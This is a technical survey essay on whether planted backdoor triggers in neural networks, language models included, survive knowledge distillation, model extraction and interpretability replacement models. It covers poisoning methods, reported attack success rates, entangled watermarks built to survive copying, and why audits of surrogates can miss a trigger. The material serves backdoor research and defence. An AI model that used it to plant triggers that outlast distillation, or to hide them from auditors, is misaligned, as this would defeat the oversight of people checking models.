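# Do distilled students and replacement models keep planted triggers?

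## Planted triggers, student models and replacement models

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behavior planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a language model might continue English prompts in English unless they contain three odd Latin words, in which case it switches to French. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, released such models as a harmless test bed, and in the larger ones the trigger causes the switch more than 98% of the time. Suppose an analyst examines only an imitation of one of these models, such as a smaller model trained to give the same answers, or a version of the original with more readable parts in place of some of its layers. The imitation may follow the original closely on ordinary text, but the usual tests of a good imitation provide very little evidence about whether it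 also switches to French.

A surrogate is a model fitted to stand in for another. People build surrogates because the original is too expensive to run, they can't access its weights, or they hope to understand it. Whether a planted trigger should survive depends on why the surrogate was built. A company that compresses a downloaded model wants the trigger to disappear, but an auditor who studies a readable copy wants it to survive, because otherwise she can't find it by inspecting the copy.

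### Planting a trigger and measuring it

The usual way to plant a trigger is to poison the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, did this with a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied a fraction of the training images, added a bright pixel or small bright pattern to the bottom right corner of each copy, changed its label to the attacker's choice, and retrained the network. To fit both the clean and the marked images, the network has to recognize digits and also detect the mark. In one version, each marked digit was relabeled as the next digit up. The retrained network gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of marked images, while its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for an honestly trained network. A customer who tested the network only on clean validation images would not discover the trigger. A similarly poisoned network for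 traffic signs read more than 90% of stop signs as speed limits when they carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note.

The poisoned examples for language models are passages of text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) includes a few from the Gaperon training data. In these, an English passage breaks off mid-sentence, the trigger follows, and the sentence continues in French or German.

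Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, give a formal definition for classifiers. Write $K$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input with correct label $y$, $\eta$ for the trigger, $x \oplus \eta$ for the input with the trigger applied, and $y_t$ for the attacker's target label. A backdoored classifier satisfies

$$\Pr[K(x) = y] \ge 1-\varepsilon, \qquad \Pr[K(x \oplus \eta) = y_t] \ge 1-\delta,$$

with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ small. So it is accurate on ordinary inputs and obedient on triggered ones. Wang and Zhao add a condition on *other* models: a classifier that nobody has tampered with should hardly ever answer $y_t$ when the trigger is present. Without that condition the definition would let in universal adversarial perturbations, which are fixed input changes that fool even models with no backdoor in them. If a student responds to a pattern of that kind, it may have inherited nothing.

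Two rates are used to measure whether a model has kept a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behavior appears, and the false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears. Neither rate means much alone. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled a student from a teacher whose trigger unlocked harmful answers. The student had an ASR of 63.3% and an FTR of 45.3%, so much of what it had learned was a general willingness to answer harmful requests, with or without the trigger.

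The ASR also depends on what the experimenter counts as the target behavior. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer triggered prompts with a fixed refusal sentence. When they searched the students' replies for that exact sentence, every student scored 0.0%. When a language model instead counted refusals in any wording, some students refused up to 85.5% of triggered prompts. The students had learned to refuse but paraphrased the sentence. A strict scoring rule can therefore give an ASR of zero even when the behavior has transferred, a particular risk with surrogates because they tend to reproduce behavior loosely.

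### Distillation and extraction

Knowledge distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's outputs on a chosen set of inputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name and its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They started from the observation that the probabilities a classifier assigns to wrong answers are informative. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but much more likely to be mistaken for one than for a carrot. The teacher's full set of probabilities includes this information, which an ordinary label leaves out.

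A network first computes a score, or logit, $z_i$ for each possible answer $i$. (For a language model the possible answers are all the tokens that could come next.) The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i^{\tau} = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 1 in normal use. Raising it flattens the distribution, so that unlikely answers become visible. In the notation of Wang and Zhao, the student minimizes the average over the distillation data of

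$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(z_S(x), y) \;+\; \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,p_S^{\tau}(x)\big),$$

where the subscripts $T$ and $S$ stand for teacher and student.

The first term is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct label $y$, and it doesn't depend on the teacher. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_{T,i}\log(p_{T,i}/p_{S,i})$, computed on the softened probabilities. It is zero when student and teacher give identical distributions, and it grows large when the student gives low probability to a label that the teacher gives high probability. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between matching the teacher and predicting the correct label. The gradients of the softened term shrink roughly as $1/\tau^2$, so multiplying the term by $\tau^2$ keeps this balance from shifting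 when the temperature changes.

Temperature also affects how much the student learns from answers the teacher rates as very unlikely. At $\tau = 1$, an answer to which the teacher gives probability $10^{-6}$ contributes almost nothing to the loss. At high temperatures, as Hinton and colleagues show, minimizing the divergence comes close to minimizing the squared difference between the teacher's and student's logits (with each set shifted to average zero), so very unlikely answers count as much as likely ones. If a backdoor leaves any trace in the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs, it is probably in the small probabilities.

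An early experiment shows that a student can acquire a behavior from data in which the behavior is absent. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the digits they used for distillation. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly, and after they raised its built-in bias toward that class, it got 98.6% of them right. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits, such as 2s that look a little like 3s. The experiment doesn't show that a trigger would transfer as easily, because a 3 resembles other digits and a good teacher's outputs reflect that resemblance, while a well-hidden backdoor should barely change the teacher's answers on ordinary inputs.

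How much the student can learn depends on which of the teacher's signals it can access, and De Muri and colleagues classify distillation methods by this access. In black-box distillation, the student trains on text the teacher writes. In grey-box distillation, it matches the teacher's logits, as in the loss above. In white-box distillation, it also imitates the teacher's intermediate activations, or features. Logits give more information than sampled text because they give the teacher's whole distribution at each position rather than a single draw from it. They include even a slight rise in the probability of a word that the teacher never writes.

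A student can pick up a planted trigger far more strongly by matching the teacher's logits than by training on its written replies. Mansurov and colleagues compared the two methods using the same 3,000 question prompts and a trigger made of words common in those prompts. The student that matched logits refused 85.5% of triggered prompts. A student of the same size that trained on written replies refused 1.5%, the same rate as the base model. Most of their results come from a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap of 84 points is unlikely to be noise.

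Model extraction means copying a model by querying it and training another model on its answers. The training step resembles black-box distillation, or grey-box distillation if the service returns probabilities. But the copier usually works without the owner's help and sees only what the interface returns. The copier also chooses the queries, which determine which parts of the original's behavior the copy is trained on.

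Clean data contains no complete trigger and no example of the target behavior. Trigger exposure is how often the trigger, or some part of it, occurs in the data used to fit the surrogate. Clean data can still have high trigger exposure. For example, if the trigger is a combination of three common words, a clean data set can contain each word thousands of times.

### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and replacement models

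The surrogates that interpretability researchers build imitate a network's internals. At each layer, and for each token of text, a language model holds a vector of numbers called an activation. On the common view, a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which makes individual neurons hard to read. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two steps as

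$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The encoder, with weights $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and offsets $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, takes the activation $x$ and computes how strongly each feature is present. The function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero, so that $f(x)$, the sparse code, is mostly zeros. The decoder assigns each feature a fixed direction, one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strength. In one of their models, He and colleagues use dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features and aim for 80 or 160 active at a time. Training in the basic version minimizes

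$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1,$$

in which the first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them.

What the features leave out is the reconstruction error,

$$e(x) = x - \hat{x}.$$

An activation $x$ is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and an error $e(x)$, so if the activation carries the information that a trigger is present, that information must be in the reconstruction, in the error, or spread over both. The original network makes use of what the SAE fails to reproduce. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the error into a linear and a nonlinear part and adds each back to the reconstruction inside a running model. Each part recovered some of the lost predictive performance, roughly in proportion to its size.

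Replacing the activation with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is also the most direct check on a trigger. One runs the rest of the network and sees whether the triggered prompt still produces French. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, make this check before they test individual features, because the swap alone sometimes suppresses the backdoor. They also distinguish detector features, which fire on triggered inputs and rarely elsewhere, from causal handles, which are features whose removal stops the target behavior or whose activation produces it. A feature can be a good detector without being a causal handle.

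An SAE describes the state of a network at one point. A transcoder imitates a step of computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, apply the idea to the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. The transcoder $\mathrm{TC}$ has the same encoder-decoder form as an SAE but a different target:

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\,\|z_{\mathrm{TC}}(x)\|_1,$$

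where $z_{\mathrm{TC}}(x)$ is the transcoder's sparse code. An SAE has to give back its own input. A transcoder receives what goes into the MLP and has to produce what comes out, so its reconstruction error is the gap between the true output and the imitated one. Since it does the same job as the MLP, it can take the MLP's place.

A replacement model is the original network after such substitutions. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, assemble theirs from a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and may contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The imitated output of layer $\ell$ is then a sum over the sparse codes $a^{\ell'}$ of every layer up to that point:

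$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

They replace all the MLPs with these imitations and leave the attention layers, which move information between tokens, unchanged. Errors accumulate because each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it. The best replacement for their 18-layer test model picked the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The team excluded easy prompts by keeping only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

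To study a single prompt closely, Ameisen and colleagues use a *local* replacement model. It freezes the original model's attention patterns on that prompt and adds the reconstruction error back in at every layer. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes this as preserving the original MLP outputs. The final output then matches the original model's exactly.

A full replacement model can lose the trigger and continue in English, but a local one always continues in French on a triggered prompt because the correction guarantees it. The French output therefore doesn't show whether the features carry the trigger's effect or whether it passes through the error term, which the method does not explain. Low average error doesn't show this either, because a secret phrase is a highly unfamiliar input. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with zero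 error on its training data might compute a different function from the original and fail badly on unfamiliar inputs.

### One input in a million

All these surrogates have something in common: their makers fit them, and usually grade them, by averages. For students the plainest grade is the one that Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, call average top-1 agreement, the share of inputs on which student and teacher give the same top answer:

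$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{\text{teacher and student give the same top answer on } x_i\}.$$

Stanton and colleagues call this kind of match fidelity, as distinct from generalization, which is how often the student is right.

A student that lost the backdoor can agree with its teacher more often than one that kept it. Suppose that one input in a million carries the trigger. A student that ignores the trigger but copies the teacher perfectly on all other inputs agrees with the teacher 99.9999% of the time. A student that always reproduces the triggered behavior but differs from the teacher on 0.1% of ordinary inputs agrees about 99.9% of the time. The first student disagrees with the teacher about a thousand times less often, even though it never reproduces the triggered behavior.

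More generally, let $r$ be the share of inputs with the trigger, $d$ the rate of disagreement on ordinary inputs, and $s$ the share of triggered inputs on which the student matches the teacher. Then

$$1 - A = (1-r)\,d + r\,(1-s).$$

Losing the trigger altogether can raise a student's error rate by at most $r$. If $r$ is one in a million, a student that keeps the trigger but makes two extra mistakes per million ordinary inputs has a higher error rate than one that loses it.

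Real students make far more mistakes than that. In the easiest case, Stanton and colleagues copied a small digit-reading network into an identical one. Agreement rose above 99%, which still allows thousands of mismatches per million. With a larger image classifier, agreement stayed far below 99%, even though the student had the same architecture as the teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports agreement that always falls short of 100%. With this many mismatches, the agreement rate can't show whether a student has a one-in-a-million behavior.

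Random testing may also miss the trigger entirely. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing no triggered inputs, and you need about three million for a 95% chance of containing at least one.

The training loss is also an average, so rare triggers barely affect it. If the teacher and student diverge by 10 on a triggered input, an enormous mismatch, that adds only 0.00001 to the average loss. If the training data contains no triggers, it adds nothing. The averages used to evaluate sparse models have the same limitation. He et al. grade their SAEs by the share of variance explained and by how well the language model performs with the reconstruction swapped in. They measure both on held-out text from the same collection of educational web pages they used for training, so an SAE could fail on every triggered prompt without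 changing either number.

A high fidelity score is not evidence that a surrogate has kept or lost a trigger. The arithmetic concerns only what an average can register, so it doesn't prove that surrogates lose triggers. A student's behavior on inputs it never trained on depends on how it generalizes, as the experiment with the missing 3s showed.

Planted triggers avoid this difficulty because the experimenter knows the rare behavior in advance, which is also why researchers use trojans as benchmarks for interpretability tools. She can write a thousand prompts, add the trigger to half of them, and measure the ASR and FTR of both the original and the surrogate. The two imaginary students, nearly indistinguishable by agreement, would score 0% and 100% on this test.

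She can also run a control by fitting a second surrogate in the same way to a model without the backdoor. When De Muri and colleagues distilled students from a clean teacher, the students still gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, and about 20% of the time after distillation on mathematics problems. Without such a control, an experimenter could easily attribute answers like these to a backdoor.

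## The case that a student trained on clean data loses the trigger

The clean-teacher control also leads to the simplest argument that students should lose triggers. Suppose two teachers give exactly the same output on every input in the distillation data, but only one of them has a backdoor. An experimenter trains a student on each, from the same starting weights and with the data in the same order. At every training step the student's weights $\theta$ change by

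$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\ell\big(S_\theta(x),\,T(x)\big),$$

where $B$ is the current batch of inputs, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The teacher $T$ enters this formula only through its outputs on the batch. Those outputs are the same for both teachers, so the two students take identical steps and end up as the same network. The student of the backdoored teacher therefore responds to the trigger exactly as much as the student of the clean teacher does, which is normally not at all.

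People who expect students to lose triggers think real distillation comes close to this case. An attacker wants a backdoor that leaves ordinary answers unchanged, and ordinary data almost never contain the trigger. But the argument may fail if the backdoor slightly changes the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs, or if the student already has a backdoor in its weights before distillation starts.

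### A network with two inputs

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and should output 1 if they add up to more than 1, and 0 otherwise. The owner also plants a trigger. Whenever $x_2=-1$, which never occurs in the task, the network should output 1 regardless of $x_1$.

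The output is a sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which exceeds one half exactly when $z$ is positive. The victim, meaning the network that someone is going to copy, computes

$$\sigma(x_1+x_2-1)\ \text{ on the task inputs}, \qquad \sigma(x_1)\ \text{ when } x_2=-1.$$

On the task inputs, $x_1+x_2-1$ is positive exactly when the sum is greater than 1, so the victim classifies them all correctly. When $x_2=-1$, the output ranges from $\sigma(0)=0.5$ to $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, so the victim predicts 1, except for a tie at $x_1=0$.

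If the first formula also applied at $x_2=-1$, the sigmoid's argument would be $x_1-2$. That lies between $-2$ and $-1$, the output would be at most 0.27, and the answer would be 0. So the backdoor has to add 2 to the argument when $x_2=-1$ and add nothing on the task inputs. A single hidden unit can do this. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, one way to write a network with the victim's values is

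$$\sigma\big(x_1+x_2-1+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)\big).$$

The last term is zero whenever $x_2$ is zero or more, and it equals 2 when $x_2=-1$.

Suppose someone extracts this network by querying it on task inputs, and the copy has a similar unit with an unknown weight $c$ in place of the 2. The derivative of the sigmoid's argument with respect to $c$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$, which is zero on every query, so training never changes $c$. The copy can match the victim perfectly on the task with any value of $c$. At $x_2=-1$ the sigmoid's argument is $x_1-2+c$, so the copy's answer there depends on the initial value of $c$.

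The extracted copy in Jia and colleagues' example is accurate on the task but has lost the trigger. At $x_2=-1$ its output peaks at $\sigma(-0.04)\approx 0.49$, just under one half, so it answers 0 for every $x_1$ in the range. The figure of $-0.04$ comes from the copy's full formula, with its ReLU units. The simpler linear formula that holds on the task inputs doesn't apply at $x_2=-1$, because at least one unit switches on or off there.

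The copy came very close to answering 1. The example shows that the queries don't determine the behavior at $x_2=-1$, not that the copy must answer 0. With only two possible answers, a copy could easily match the owner's answer by chance. It is much less likely to match a real target behavior by chance, such as one particular label out of a hundred or a switch into French.

### Watermarks that disappear in the copy

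Jia and colleagues cared about this because of watermarks. A watermark here is a backdoor that a model's owner plants on purpose. If a rival's model gives the secret answer to the secret trigger, the owner has evidence that the rival copied the model. If the watermark disappears during extraction, the owner can't use it to expose the theft.

They tested an ordinary watermark of this kind as a baseline. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the watermark worked on 99.98% of marked images in the victim but only 0.31% in the extracted copy, while accuracy on the task barely changed. That is about the rate expected from a network that classifies the digit and doesn't respond to the mark. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and a set of spoken commands, most marked inputs likewise produced the owner's answer in the victim, but fewer than one in ten did in the copy.

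The results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small color photographs, are much weaker evidence because the victim model itself had learned the baseline watermark poorly, so there was little of it to lose in copying.

Jia and colleagues found that ordinary and watermarked inputs largely used different neurons, which helps explain why a copy learns to read digits but not the watermark. A large network has spare capacity, and using it is the easiest way to memorize a few odd examples. The hidden unit in the two-input network is an extreme case, because it does nothing except on the trigger. A copy trained on ordinary answers needs its own version of the neurons that produced those answers, but it doesn't need the others because they contributed nothing to what the copier observed.

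This also suggests that the argument should fail if the trigger and the task use the same neurons, because someone copying the task might then copy the trigger too. The entangled watermarks in the paper's title are an attempt to create that overlap.

### Six standard backdoors in language models

Before designing any triggers of their own, De Muri and colleagues ran the equivalent test on six Llama 2 language models with standard backdoors from earlier research. Each backdoor's trigger is supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The researchers distilled each model into a clean Llama 2 Chat model with 7 billion parameters by matching logits on Alpaca, a popular public instruction dataset. Then they gave the teachers and students 300 harmful requests and had a language model judge the answers.

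| Backdoor | Kind of trigger | Teacher FTR | Teacher ASR | Student FTR | Student ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | one made-up word | 2.7% | 23.3% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| MTBA | any one of three strings | 5.0% | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA | three strings together | 5.3% | 36.7% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Sleeper | a phrase stating the year | 4.7% | 21.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| VPI | mention of a chosen topic | 3.3% | 19.3% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
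| RLHF-p | a code word at the end | 12.7% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

No student's attack success rate reaches 6%. For three of the six backdoors, the trigger doesn't make the student more likely to comply. The largest increase among the other three is 3 percentage points, or nine answers out of 300, which chance could plausibly produce across six comparisons.

Five of the six teachers had weak backdoors, though, complying with only 10% to 37% of triggered requests. The MTBA teacher's compliance rose from 5.0% without the trigger to 10.3% with it, so even a perfect copy would have shown an effect of about five points. The results for these five teachers are compatible with students losing backdoors, but stronger backdoors would have made a fairer test.

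The last row is the strongest evidence. The teacher's makers planted its backdoor by poisoning the human feedback used to train it. With the code word, the teacher's rate was 93.3% and the student's was 2.0%. The student did inherit the teacher's weaker performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Both scored 38%, while the clean model scored 46%.

De Muri and colleagues attribute the loss to students rarely seeing the trigger during distillation. Attackers choose rare words so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, so the trigger words are missing from Alpaca's instructions or appear in only about 1% of them. When the researchers built a trigger, called T-MTB, from words that are common in distillation data, students did inherit it. This supports their explanation, but it also means the reassuring result doesn't hold for every trigger.

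Mansurov and colleagues trained four students on written replies, and none kept the trigger, even though it was made of common words. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of triggered prompts, while the students refused 1.12% on average, compared with 0.75% before distillation.

Mansurov and colleagues can rule out that the training was too weak to transfer anything, because the same method transferred a different hidden property. They fine-tuned a teacher on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a science exam, and had it reply to everyday prompts unrelated to the exam. Their smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, rose from 50.00% to 57.25% on the exam after training on those replies. It scored 49.23% when the replies came from a teacher without the exam training. The same student, trained in the same way on the backdoored teacher's replies, refused none of the triggered prompts.

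They suggest that exam training shifts a teacher's word choices in many places, even in replies unrelated to the exam, so a student has plenty to learn from. A backdoor, by contrast, is a conditional rule that changes very little when its condition doesn't hold. But it does change something, since the students in the same study that matched logits picked up the common-word trigger, some of them strongly. This is the first gap in the argument from identical teachers, and training on sampled text rather than logits comes closer to closing it.

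### Learning from the data instead of the teacher

If the distillation data contained the trigger, a student could have learned the backdoor directly from the data, so a working trigger doesn't show that the student inherited it from the teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited or Learned?* by training some students with no teacher. They put the trigger, a rare two-letter string meant to produce a fixed refusal, in 150 of 3,000 training prompts. The students without a teacher trained on human-written replies, with the refusal as the reply to each triggered prompt.

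When the trigger string came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one. The Llama students' selectivity, which is the refusal rate on the exact trigger minus the average rate on six other short strings, was 0.910 with a backdoored teacher and 0.886 without a teacher. Most of what these students seemed to inherit from the teacher therefore came from ordinary data poisoning. However, the smallest student, from the Qwen family, learned the same backdoor only with a teacher.

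Some students failed to learn the trigger even though it was in their data. When the string appeared at random positions, Qwen teachers refused 96% of triggered prompts, while their distilled students refused 16%. The students also refused 19% of prompts that contained one of the other strings, so they weren't responding specifically to the trigger. A few dozen or even 150 examples may not be enough for a small student. Sumit and colleagues note that in earlier work, naive rare triggers did not transfer at all unless the student was exposed to the trigger.

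### Distillation used as a repair

Some researchers use distillation to clean a network that is already backdoored. Their results show how well this cleaning works, which is a different question from whether students lose triggers.

The best-known method of this kind is *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021). A defender has a backdoored image classifier and a set of clean images 5% the size of the original training set. She fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on the clean images, which weakens the backdoor somewhat, and uses this copy as the teacher. The student is the original backdoored classifier, which trains on the same clean images to give the correct labels and to respond to the same regions of each image as the teacher.

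To compare regions, the method uses attention maps. A layer of an image network produces a grid of activations $F_i$ for each of its channels $i$. The attention map adds up the squares across channels, and the loss measures how far apart the two normalized maps are:

$$\mathcal{A}(F)=\sum_i F_i^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}=\left\|\frac{\mathcal{A}(F_T)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_T)\|_2}-\frac{\mathcal{A}(F_S)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_S)\|_2}\right\|_2.$$

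The map has large values wherever the layer responds strongly. In a network with a BadNets-style backdoor, the map of a triggered image centers on the corner with the patch.

Averaged over six kinds of backdoor, the method cut the attack success rate from 99.04% to 7.22%. Fine-tuning alone, on the same clean images, left it at 37.36%. The method also lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.50% to 80.83%. The most persistent trigger, which the attacker had designed by working backward from the network's neurons, still succeeded 19.63% of the time.

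In the experiments on watermarks and language models, the student started without a backdoor, and the question was whether it would acquire one. Here the student starts with the backdoor, and training on clean data might remove it. If clean data don't constrain how a network responds to the trigger, this student should keep its backdoor, for the same reason that a clean student should not acquire one.

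A side experiment by Li and colleagues shows this. When they matched raw activations instead of attention maps, a BadNets-style backdoor survived with an ASR of 98.44%. They attribute this to the neurons responsible for the backdoor barely firing on clean images. The student's activations for those neurons already match the teacher's on every image in the data, so training has nothing to correct.

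The reason attention maps do better is less clear. Li and colleagues argue that a map pools all the channels, so backdoor neurons get a training signal even when clean images don't activate them. This explanation is incomplete because the derivative of $F_i^2$ is $2F_i$, which is zero for a completely inactive neuron, so the signal can reach only neurons that respond at least weakly. The repair also works by changing weights that already hold a backdoor, so a low ASR afterwards is weak evidence about whether a fresh student would have copied the backdoor.

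Han, Song and colleagues came closer to separating the two questions in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024), because they varied the student's starting point. An encoder is a network that turns images into general-purpose features, which other people use to train their own classifiers. A backdoor in the encoder can pass to all of those classifiers. Han and colleagues took encoders with two kinds of backdoor and used a fine-tuned copy of each as the teacher.

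With the first backdoor, BadEncoder, classifiers built on the poisoned encoder had an average ASR of 99.17%. Distillation reduced it to 27.50% when the student started as the poisoned encoder and to 17.48% when it started from random weights. With the second, BASSL, the ASR fell from 62.01% to 9.32% with the poisoned start and 5.89% with the random one. Random weights gave a lower ASR in both cases, as one would expect if part of the remaining backdoor comes from the student's poisoned starting weights.

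The blank students' rates are hard to interpret without a clean encoder for comparison. Han and colleagues' ASR formula counts every triggered image that the classifier assigns to the target class, including images that belong there. With ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier would have an ASR of 10%, so some of the remaining "successes" are probably correct answers.

One newer attack, BLTO, mostly survived the repair, with its ASR falling only from 52.45% to 40.95%. Its designers optimize the trigger together with the encoder's features, and Han and colleagues suspect that this entangles the backdoor with features the encoder needs for ordinary images. That fits what Jia and colleagues found about separate neurons, since a backdoor in spare capacity is easier to leave behind than one that shares the task's features.

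Later work has also questioned whether a low ASR means a repair is complete. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) argues that repaired models can keep features of the old backdoor, and describes two ways to reactivate it, one of which needs only queries to the repaired model. This is a serious worry for a student initialized from the backdoored network. It applies much less to a student initialized with random weights, because it has no old backdoor to keep.

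### Who gains when the trigger disappears

If a company starts from a student it trusts and distills on data it controls, the student probably won't inherit a standard rare-word backdoor from its teacher, even if the company doesn't know the backdoor exists. Distillation doesn't guarantee this, because an attacker who expects it can choose a trigger to survive it.

The same results are bad news for an auditor who hopes to learn about the teacher by studying the student. Even if she knew the code word for the strongest backdoor in De Muri and colleagues' test, which is far more than she could normally expect, trying it on the student with all 300 harmful requests would produce only six harmful answers. The clean model they started from gives about three without any trigger. She could reasonably report that the student is fine, but she would have learned almost nothing about a teacher that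 complies 93% of the time.

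## The case that image and audio students inherit triggers tied to the main task

Some researchers think standard triggers disappear in students only because the teacher handles them with separate neurons. In their view, a teacher that detects the trigger with the same features it uses for its main task will pass the trigger on, even if the student's training data never includes it. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, with a little from speech.

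A linear model makes the idea precise. Suppose a teacher multiplies each input vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $\theta$, and a copier knows its answers to the queries $x_1,\dots,x_n$. If a triggered input is a weighted sum of those queries, $x_w=\sum_i a_i x_i$, then

$$\theta x_w=\sum_i a_i\,\theta x_i.$$

The right-hand side contains only answers the copier already has, so a linear copy that matches the teacher on the queries must also match it on the triggered input. Suppose instead that $x_w$ is orthogonal to every query ($x_w^\top x_i=0$). Adding $v\,x_w^\top$ to $\theta$, for any vector $v$, changes the response to the trigger without changing any answer to a query. The copy's response to the trigger then depends on its starting weights, as in the two-input network.

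Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, prove a similar failure result for linear models and extend the idea to deep networks. At each layer, they measure how similar a network's activations are on triggered and ordinary inputs. They take the lowest value because they expect a single layer that separates triggered from ordinary inputs to block the transfer. The extension to deep networks is an analogy, not a proof, because a student forms its own features.

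### Training a network to mix the two

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia et al.) proposes Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE), which creates this overlap deliberately. The owner picks a source class and a target class, adds a mark to examples of the source class, and trains the network to give them the target label. In one version, the owner labels marked pictures of bags as T-shirts. Unlike an ordinary watermark, EWE also trains the network to represent marked bags the way it represents real T-shirts.

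It does so with the soft nearest neighbor loss. Let $x_i$ be a layer's activations on example $i$, and let $y_i$ record whether the example is a marked bag or a real T-shirt. Over $N$ examples,

$$\mathrm{SNNL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/T}}.$$

Each exponential is close to 1 when two examples have similar activations and close to 0 when they don't. The denominator sums these values between example $i$ and all the others, while the numerator includes only the others in its own group. The fraction is therefore the share of the example's neighborhood that belongs to its own group. At a low temperature $T$, only the nearest neighbors matter.

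If marked bags and T-shirts form two distant clusters, every fraction is near 1 and the loss is near 0. If two equally large groups mix completely, each fraction is about one half and the loss rises to about $\log 2\approx 0.69$. Jia and colleagues want the groups to mix, so they subtract this loss from the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}-\kappa\sum_{\ell}\mathrm{SNNL}_{\ell}.$$

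The cross-entropy term trains the network to predict the labels, the sum runs over the layers, and $\kappa$ sets how much accuracy the owner will risk for more mixing. The network trains on ordinary batches with $\kappa=0$ between batches that contain marked examples.

Activations are the outputs of individual neurons, so two inputs can be close at a layer only if the same neurons respond to both by similar amounts. A neuron that fired strongly on the mark and never on T-shirts would keep marked images and T-shirts apart, so training now discourages it. The network has to label a marked bag "T-shirt" using the neurons that recognize real T-shirts, which the copy has to reproduce anyway. But the copy must also learn to activate those neurons when it sees a marked bag, and no query contains one. We would therefore expect the copy to inherit the trigger only partially, as Jia and colleagues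 found.

| Data and network | Ordinary mark in the copy | Entangled mark in the original | Entangled mark in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.0% | 87.8% | 58.1% |
| Speech Commands | 3.6% | 96.5% | 41.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 5.7% | 94.2% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 7.8% | 25.7% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 8.3% | 67.9% | 21.6% |

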